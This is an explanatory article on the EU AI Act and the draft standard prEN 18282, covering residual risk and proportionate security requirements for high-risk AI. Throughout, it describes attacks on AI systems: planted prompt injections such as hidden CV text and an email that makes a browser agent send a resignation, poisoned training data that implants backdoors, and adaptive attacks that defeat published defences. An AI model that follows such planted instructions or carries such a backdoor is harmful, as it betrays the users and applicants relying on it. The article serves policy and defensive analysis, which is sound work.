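# Residual risk and proportionate security requirements in technical standards for AI systems

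## The AI Act, harmonised standards and the draft cybersecurity standard

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans some practices and places few or no requirements on most AI systems. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools and the safety components of regulated products. These systems must withstand attack to an "appropriate" level, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures, must be acceptable. The Act does not quantify either requirement and leaves that to technical standards. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft.

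### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift or a medical device. Second, it is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. A provider can treat a system on that list as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market.

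In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to narrow the product route. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous.

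The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider is a company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a CV-screening tool under its own brand and a bank uses it to sift applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The security and risk management requirements discussed here bind the provider, which must meet them before the first sale and keep meeting them afterwards, often without seeing how each customer uses the product.

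### How a standard fills in a law

In EU product law, legislators have long written essential requirements in general terms and left engineers in standards committees to work out the detail. Toys must by law be safe, for example, and standards specify how to test them. The AI Act follows the same pattern. Articles 9 to 15 set out its essential requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

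A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, are responsible for the AI standards and set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and quality management.

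Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the incentive to follow them is the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has reviewed a finished standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others. The burden of proof then shifts to any authority that doubts the system's compliance. A provider who doesn't use the standard has to make the whole case for compliance from the text of the Act.

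Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts as a fallback. If the standard for even one requirement, such as cybersecurity, is missing and no common specification covers it, the manufacturer loses the option.

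### The security requirement: Article 15(5)

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Paragraph 5 requires them to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must be appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, they must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks.

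The paragraph sets no threshold and lists no approved techniques. The European Commission's *Article 15* states in its non-binding summary that solutions should be tailored to the system's risks and context.

Article 15(5) lists the kinds of attack and weakness it covers. The draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, defines each of them.

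- Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data that a model learns from. Someone slips falsified hiring records into the training data of a recruitment tool, and the tool learns to favour graduates of one college.
- Model poisoning is tampering with the model itself, with its training process or with ready-made components. A provider builds a face-recognition system on a free model from the internet in which a stranger has planted a backdoor, and the finished system accepts anyone who wears a certain pair of glasses.
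- Adversarial examples are inputs with small alterations that cause a large error; the attack also goes by the name of model evasion. A faint pattern of noise, invisible to a doctor, makes a diagnostic system read a diseased scan as healthy.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information that the system should keep to itself, such as training data, model parameters or hidden instructions. By putting many careful queries to a medical model, an attacker works out that a particular patient's record was in the training data.
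- Model flaws are weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation. An essay-grading system gives higher marks to longer texts, and pupils discover that they can paste in filler.

The Act lists model flaws alongside attacks, although a flaw is not an attack and, as the drafters note, exists whether or not anyone exploits it. The security requirement therefore covers some ordinary design defects once an outsider can exploit them.

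The list omits prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a model's input to make it act against its intended use. The draft standard defines a direct form, in which the attacker types the instructions into the system, and an indirect form, in which the attacker hides them in material the system will read later. For example, a job applicant might add a line of white text to a CV telling the screening tool to rank them first. The Act's phrase about inputs designed to cause a mistake can be read broadly enough to include prompt injection. The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits poorly because it describes a small perturbation of a normal input, and planted instructions need not be small or resemble noise.

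According to the draft's contents list, each of the five items from the Act has its own part of Clause 10, with separate headings for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. But threats to generative models, including large language models, share a single undivided subclause of about a page. That is little coverage for systems that many providers are now building, though other clauses and the annexes may well add to it, and the text can still change.

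### The remaining risk: Article 9(5)

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, which means identifying the AI system's risks, evaluating them and taking measures against them. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, paragraph 5 requires the provider to take measures until both the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are "judged to be acceptable". A system with many small remaining risks could therefore fail the overall test even if each risk is acceptable on its own.

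Under the same paragraph, the provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it should then add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training. For prompt injection in a recruitment tool, this order would favour designing the tool so that text inside a CV cannot trigger any action, rather than warning in the manual that applicants may try to cheat.

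The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and it is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft cybersecurity standard repeats this definition and adds a second, for "cybersecurity risk", adapted from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The second definition covers potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting the AI system, and a note to it refers to harm to an organisation. A risk can be small under the second definition and large under the first, as when an attack causes a bank little loss but deprives a rejected applicant of a job. A provider that has counted only its own or its customer's losses has therefore not yet done what Article 9(5) requires.

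The drafters seem aware of the gap, because they leave the final judgement to the provider's overall risk management process. According to its introduction, prEN 18282 offers methods for identifying AI-specific vulnerabilities, threats and risks, but does not set up a separate risk management system. The provider can feed the findings into the overall process under Article 9, which a second draft, prEN 18228, is to describe. The provider therefore needs both standards, because each depends on the other.

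The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, but it made two changes that affect how they apply. First, a new Article 42(3) repeats a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act that a high-risk system counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the conditions of Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. A recital confirms that this holds only to the extent that the declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. Second, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where sectoral product law already protects people equally well, so that particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 can be limited for the products concerned. For some providers, prEN 18282 will therefore not be the only way to comply.

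### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission sent its request for the standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the committees missed that deadline. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committees also missed.

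According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the two organisations' boards decided in October 2025 to let committees publish a draft directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, with the aim of delivering by the end of 2026. National standards bodies comment and vote at that stage, and a second, formal vote normally follows. Skipping the second vote saves months, but it also removes a chance for national bodies to review the text after the committee has dealt with their comments.

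The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite the delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons.

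Fixed dates give certainty, but they mean the obligations no longer depend on whether the standards are ready. If the cybersecurity standard is delayed again, Article 15(5) will still apply, and providers will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means. The rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

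### Where the three standards stand

Three standards matter most for the security of a high-risk system. In early December 2026 they are at different stages.

| Standard | Subject | Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Article 17 | Final; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Draft of May 2026; planned publication 12 January 2027 |
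| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | Draft of May 2026; German comment period closed on 11 November 2026 |

EN 18286 is the first AI standard to carry the presumption of conformity. National bodies had twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, to vote and comment on the draft (Adam Leon Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. The standard covers the provider's organisational procedures, responsibilities and records, so even full compliance gives no presumption that the provider's system resists an attack.

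The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to the German standards institute DIN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The German comment period for the risk management draft did not open until 11 September, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). No results from either enquiry appear to be public. In late October, the Parliament's research service still listed every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

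EN 18286 was adopted a little under six months after its enquiry ended and cited three months later. If prEN 18282 is published in January 2027 as planned and the Commission's review also takes three months, providers would have a cited cybersecurity standard in April, between seven and eight months before the first high-risk rules apply. If the risk management standard takes as long as EN 18286 did, counting from the close of the German comment period, it would be cited in August 2027, four months before those rules apply. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from a single case, and a draft that attracts heavy criticism or loses its vote will take longer.

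Two recent moves suggest that the standard-setting process is under strain. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average time for making a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). On 27 November Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, pressed for more openness in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Speed and openness can conflict, but a committee that decides how much security is enough owes the public some of both.

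### What the draft offers, and Principle 4

The clause headings of prEN 18282 follow the order a provider would work in. The provider determines the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and establishes which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. Clause 9.3 deals with risk acceptance and Clause 11.9 with acceptance criteria for tests. Conventional security, such as patched servers and protected passwords, is outside the draft's scope, and the drafters refer providers to existing standards for it.

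The introduction to the draft standard sets out four principles for interpreting it. Under the fourth, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". It aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" of AI-specific risks, in line with the state of the art, which means roughly the best-established technical practice of the time.

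The scope clause, two pages later, is firmer. It says the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution adequately achieves a given security goal. An assessor with such criteria must be able to fail a system. Yet under Principle 4, a system that passes may still be compromised by an attacker the next day, even if its provider has done everything the standard required. Both statements must hold for the standard to be useful, so everyone who writes, follows or checks it needs to know how it can demand security without guaranteeing it.

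## Why a standard cannot promise protection against all attacks

prEN 18282 does not guarantee protection against every attack, and recent research supports that choice. The obstacle depends on the type of attack. Image classifiers accept far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data. An attacker may need only a few hundred documents among many millions to poison a model's training data. A provider can still promise to limit the damage that a compromised system can do.

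### Adversarial examples: too many inputs to test

Researchers often test image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs only 32 pixels high and wide. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. If an attacker can raise or lower each value by one level or leave it unchanged, one photograph has 3 to the power of 3,072 variants, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The changes are too faint to see. Testing a billion variants would cover practically none of them, and medical scans usually have many more pixels.

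Testers use algorithms that search for the change most likely to cause an error. A successful search proves that the model is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful one does not prove that it is secure, because a better algorithm may succeed later, as has often happened. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers regularly used variants of simple, known attacks to break defences published at leading conferences.

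### What a certificate proves

A mathematical proof avoids the search altogether. A model has certified robustness on an input if someone has proved that no change within stated limits alters its answer. A common method is randomised smoothing. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the model classify them all and takes the majority vote as the answer. A small deliberate change can shift that vote only so far. If the model picks the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, no change smaller than the radius R can overturn the result:

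R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ at 0.25, a p of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and 99% gives 0.58. The developer cannot observe p directly and uses a cautious estimate from the sample, so the proof holds with high probability rather than certainty. The method also needs a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), a paper on speeding it up, the original procedure uses up to 100,000 noisy copies per picture. Certifying 50,000 pictures that way takes more than 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, or nearly two minutes each.

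The radius in this formula measures the length of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, moving every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one level has a length of 0.22, so a radius of 0.32 covers it. Moving every value by two levels has a length of 0.43 and falls outside that radius. A sticker that turns a patch of four by four pixels from white to black has a length of almost 7, so the proof does not cover it.

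A certificate in one measure of change does not carry over to another either. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), researchers certified a network intrusion detector against changes up to a certain overall length, then attacked it with changes limited in size for each feature. The detector did up to 30 percentage points better than its certificate required, but the researchers warn that this does not extend the proof, because the two measures describe different sets of attacks.

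Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly, with proof that no change within a given radius would alter the result. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) defines the corresponding error rate as the share of inputs for which at least one change within the radius produces a wrong answer. Since this rate is hard to compute directly, researchers calculate a safe radius for each input and count the inputs whose safe radius is large enough.

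*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% and 86.1% at a radius of 0.5, depending on the type of noise. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 69.8%. The radius limits the sum of all changes to an image (the ℓ1 measure), so on the usual scale an attacker could shift 127 of the 3,072 colour values by one level each, or a single value by half its range. Even at 86.1%, about one photograph in seven has no certificate.

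The method is fast because it calculates how noise passes through a simplified, locally linear version of the model. To the extent that the real model behaves differently, the new figures are estimated rather than proven, and a cautious assessor might prefer the older 69.8%.

Certificates suit attacks that consist of small changes to the input, such as faint noise on a diagnostic scan. A standard could require a minimum certified accuracy at a given radius, and providers would then give a real but narrow guarantee. A sentence that a job applicant plants in a CV is not a small change in this sense, so these certificates give no guarantee against prompt injection.

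### Prompt injection: one stream of text

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C starts from the comparison many security professionals make between the two attacks. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent this by fixing the command beforehand and passing in the user's text separately, so that the database can never treat the text as a command.

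A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions and the CV to be assessed reach it as one stream of text, and the model predicts the next word fragment from all of it. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to give instructions priority or scan for suspicious phrases, but each of these measures adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and tells risk owners to manage it as a residual risk through design, construction and operation.

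AI laboratories have said much the same. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) concerns a browser agent, an AI system that clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses. In one attack it found, the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email causes the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

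A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 1.4% of the time against its own browser agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. It added that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk and that no browser agent is immune. Both companies sell such agents and had strong commercial reasons to say otherwise, which makes their admissions somewhat more credible. The admissions still don't prove that full protection is impossible, because David C describes a property of current language models, and someone may yet build one that keeps instructions and data apart.

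### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Until recently, most people who proposed a defence against prompt injection tested it on a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published a more realistic test. They tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, on twelve published defences. Some of these were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules.

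Some defences added instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Others trained the model on earlier attacks, put a separate filter model in front of it, or relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly did not know about. For each defence, the team picked the attack method it thought most likely to succeed, usually an automated loop that proposes an attack, tests it and uses the result to improve it. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

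Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, still let 71% of attacks through. MELON, which relies on a hidden check, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew about it. On a selection of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants between them succeeded in all.

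Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also note that filters stop unsophisticated attackers and remain useful as one layer among several. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a casual cheat would get through. It does show that a good result on known attacks gives little assurance of protection against new ones.

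### Results from 2026

Later experiments also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the difference was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small open model, average success rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones, and on a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON were again among the defences that looked strong against fixed attacks and did much worse against adaptive ones. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, showed that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

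Defences have improved too. *MINE* removes suspicious passages from a document before the model answers questions about it. Its developers tested it against an attacker who had full knowledge of the method and planted two passages at opposite ends of the text. *MINE* (2026) reports that this attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of questions and 23.20% on another. The developers designed the attack themselves, so an outsider's attack may well succeed more often.

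The strongest evidence against the pessimists is Anthropic's finding, reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result depends on two safeguards around the model, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. In undated guidance for users of its Chrome extension, Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.

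Google DeepMind published a much harsher test in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker made up of sixteen AI agents that work in teams, share notes and compare their best attempts. The agents had up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. In one, an assistant books a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to enter a blood pressure reading in a health app. The researchers chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass merely by recognising a dangerous request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting the attacks in 66% of scenarios. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted them in 1%.

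A model's measured security depends on which model attacks it. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in 99 to 100% of scenarios over the first 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, the figure fell to 87%. A provider that had tested only with the weaker attackers would have reported near-perfect security in good faith. A standard that promised protection against all attacks would have to cover attacks by models that nobody has built yet.

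Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its models, so their figures probably overstate the risk to customers. They did not test Claude Opus 5, and their result does not contradict Anthropic's. But Google's protections do not stop every attack. In a separate experiment with them switched on, attacks on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded within 25 tries in 6 of 80 scenarios.

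### Data poisoning: a few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. Under that assumption, large models would be safer because they learn from more text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones correspondingly more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to create a backdoor that would make a model write normally until a certain phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

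The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, but the extra clean text did not weaken the backdoor. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference.

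A standard that capped unverified data at, say, 0.1% would therefore achieve little, because it would still allow more than 150,000 unverified documents of the length used in the experiment into the largest training set. Testing the finished model cannot replace checking the data, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger phrase, which the tester does not know.

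The experiment does not show that anyone can take over a commercial product with 250 web pages. The attack aimed only to make the model produce gibberish, and more complex behaviour may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The defender has one advantage, because the attacker must commit first and the provider can then inspect both the data and the model. But a provider that builds on a free model from the internet often has no training data to inspect.

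### Why firm requirements remain possible

No defence is perfect, so every system would fail a standard that required success against every attack. No provider could honestly declare, for example, that its language model resists all prompt injection. But a standard can set requirements other than success against every attacker, so a provider would be wrong to argue that it can only recommend good practice.

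An assessor can check whether a diagnostic system reaches a required certified accuracy at a given radius, whether a provider knows where its training data came from, and whether a recruitment tool can send email. Each check has a definite answer, and a provider can fail any of them. A requirement can even amount to a ban. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

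The provider's argument has more force against requirements that name a particular technique. If a committee had made one of the twelve defences compulsory in early 2025, providers would have had to install something that researchers were about to break. Under Principle 3 of prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC would let a provider use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible for methods, but assessors should not let providers apply it to the goals as well.

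### Limiting what a hijacked system can do

The draft standard defines a "control" as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack. Under model poisoning, the heading for controls also includes "Impact limitation". A provider can use controls to offer limits on the consequences of an attack, in addition to a lower probability of failure.

A provider can take decisions about permitted actions out of the model and put them into ordinary program code. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool can allow the model only to write a score into one database field. A CV with planted instructions may still get an undeserved score, but it cannot make the tool send other applicants' files to a stranger, because the code does not allow that action. This holds whatever the attacker writes, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, and even if the model has a backdoor. The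 guarantee depends on the code being correct and secure, which is a matter of conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves to other standards.

David C passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. A company would not let an unknown applicant search its personnel files, so a model reading the applicant's CV should not be able to search them either.

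*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used application code to check each answer before the user saw it, and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works for things that code can recognise, such as a password, but simple code cannot recognise an unfairly generous assessment.

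Limiting an AI system's actions makes it less useful, though how much less varies a great deal. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, tracks where each piece of data came from and lets ordinary code decide whether an action may use it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the designers' results on a standard benchmark. Under attack, the protected agent solved 77% of the tasks, and no injection of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded. An unprotected agent solved 84%. The protected agent also had to process nearly three times as much text. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for a recruitment tool, though a provider whose customers compare products on speed and convenience may disagree.

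Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe works on security tools of this type, tested Progent, which checks every action against a set of permissions. On a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about fifteen times as many calls to the model. The test used one weak model and one kind of tailored attack, so it provides little evidence either way. Some attacks still succeeded, possibly because a language model helps write Progent's permissions, which lets an attacker influence part of the decision.

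Some tasks do not fit this approach. For example, a user may want an assistant to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. This feature only works if a stranger's text can trigger an action. Designers usually ask the user to confirm such actions, but people who must confirm things all day stop reading what they confirm. Information can also leak by indirect routes. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such routes against their own system.

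The most serious gap for high-risk AI systems is that these limits apply only to actions. If the harm lies in the output itself, there is no forbidden action to block, and such cases are expressly outside CaMeL's scope. Many high-risk systems produce exactly this kind of output: a ranking of applicants, a grade, a diagnosis. The provider of a recruitment tool can score each CV in a separate session, so that text planted in one CV cannot change anyone else's score. But an applicant who plants text can still raise their own score above those of more honest applicants. The only protections against this are defences that make the attack less likely to succeed and a recruiter who reads the CV before deciding.

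## How security requirements are scaled to the risk

No provider can stop every attack, so each must decide how much protection its system needs. Under prEN 18282, the provider works this out step by step from an analysis of the system. Other security standards set the same requirements for everyone, offer increasing levels of protection, or specify how strong an attacker a product must withstand. The methods differ most in who decides how much protection is enough and in how easily an outsider can check that decision.

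### From circumstances to measures in prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's published introduction and contents list show the order of the steps and how they connect. Clause 5 contains the framework, Clauses 6 to 9 contain the analysis, and Clause 10 contains the measures. A recruitment tool that learns from its customers' past hiring records, and that the provider retrains every month, can serve as an example.

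Under Clause 6, the provider determines the relevant circumstances. It uses facts about the product, such as its purpose, users and data sources, to describe the system in use and the assets that need protection. Annex D, which is binding, covers AI-specific assets. For the recruitment tool, these would include the model and the hiring records. The most important fact may be an ordinary one, for example that forty customers can upload records and nobody at the provider reads them.

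The drafters make this step needlessly hard by defining "circumstances" as situational, short-term conditions and using a separate word, "environment", for structural, long-term factors. On a literal reading, a hospital's permanent computer network is part of the environment and not one of the circumstances. Article 15(5) of the AI Act refers to "relevant circumstances" without this limit, so a provider would be unwise to leave out the long-term factors.

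Under Clause 7, the provider examines the system for AI-specific vulnerabilities and lists them. The recruitment tool has an obvious one, because it learns from records that its provider has not checked. Clause 8 covers threats, meaning what an attacker might do. A customer's employee could upload falsified records to favour graduates of one college, or a competitor could copy the model by sending it thousands of queries.

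Both clauses have a subclause that links vulnerabilities, threats and measures. The links matter because, as the drafters note, a risk can arise when a threat exploits a vulnerability. If the provider trained the tool only on its own locked archive, the employee with the falsified records could not get them into the training data.

In Clause 9, the provider determines which of these risks are relevant. The scaling depends heavily on this step, because a provider that dismisses a risk has little reason to select measures against it. Yet Clause 9 is little more than a page long, while the measures take up about twelve. Its headings cover relevance, risk acceptance and the link to the system's other risk controls. None of them mentions estimating probability or severity, although the draft defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the two. The drafters may expect the provider to estimate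 both in its general risk management.

Clause 10 starts from the relevant risks and ends with measures in place. The recruitment tool's provider might fill in the five headings for data poisoning as follows.

- Prevent: accept hiring records only from named, verified accounts.
- Detect: look for sudden changes, such as one college's graduates doing far better than the month before.
- Respond: stop the retraining and set the suspect records aside.
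- Resolve: delete the falsified records and retrain the model from a clean copy.
- Control: cap the influence that any single customer's records can have on the model.

As in Article 15(5), the words "where appropriate" mean that a provider need not use all five against every threat. Under Principle 3, the provider can also replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable. Clause 11 covers testing. The headings of Clause 12 cover the documentation of circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks and measures, in the same order as the earlier steps.

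An assessor can therefore trace any measure back to the facts that justify it, but it is much harder to trace forward from a fact the provider left out. If the provider's description under Clause 6 is of a tool for internal promotions, the threats listed may not include hostile outsiders. The file will look complete even if half the customers use the tool for public vacancies.

### What the draft leaves to other standards

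The provider includes the relevant security risks and the chosen measures in its general risk management under Article 9. That process also covers harm unrelated to attackers, which a security measure can make worse. For example, a filter that rejects CVs with unusual formatting may stop some planted instructions but also shut out applicants who use software for the blind. The provider has to weigh the security gain against the discrimination in its general risk management, not under the cybersecurity standard.

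prEN 18282 leaves conventional IT security to other standards. Annex C lists related standards and Annex B recommends organisational controls, but neither annex is binding. A single attack can cross this division, even though it is reasonable in principle. For example, an attacker could use a conventional method, such as stealing an administrator's password, to achieve an AI-specific result, such as replacing the model with a doctored copy. A provider can follow prEN 18282 carefully and still have its system compromised this way.

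### Four methods compared

EN 40000-1-2, the general standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, relies on risk assessment, as prEN 18282 does. EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, such as those that run factories and waterworks. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products, and the EU's certification scheme EUCC builds on them.

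| Method | Who sets the level | What an assessor checks | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (prEN 18282, EN 40000-1-2) | The provider or manufacturer | Whether the analysis is complete and the measures follow from it | The provider understates the risk |
| Fixed baseline (ETSI EN 304 223) | The standards committee | Whether each item is in place | Too much for some systems, too little for others |
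| Graded levels (IEC 62443) | Usually the operator of the plant | Whether the product has the features listed for its level | The listed features miss the actual threat |
| Attacker strength (Common Criteria, EUCC) | The developer, or a group that writes a common profile | Whether a laboratory's attacks succeed | The evaluation covers too little or goes out of date |

### Risk assessment: EN 40000-1-2

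The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, EN 40000-1-2, was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, and more than thirty others are being developed. It applies to products as different as door locks, routers and browsers, so a single list of measures could hardly have suited them all.

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (draft, October 2025) explains proportionality in terms of the size of the loss or disruption and the likelihood that it occurs. A manufacturer can reduce either. The manufacturer describes the product, sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies assets and threats, estimates and evaluates the risks, and treats them.

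The manufacturer also has to consider how people will actually use the product. In the draft's example, users of a smart lock share their access credentials informally, and tenants connect the lock to other companies' home automation. A manufacturer that assessed only the careful use described in the manual would underestimate the risk.

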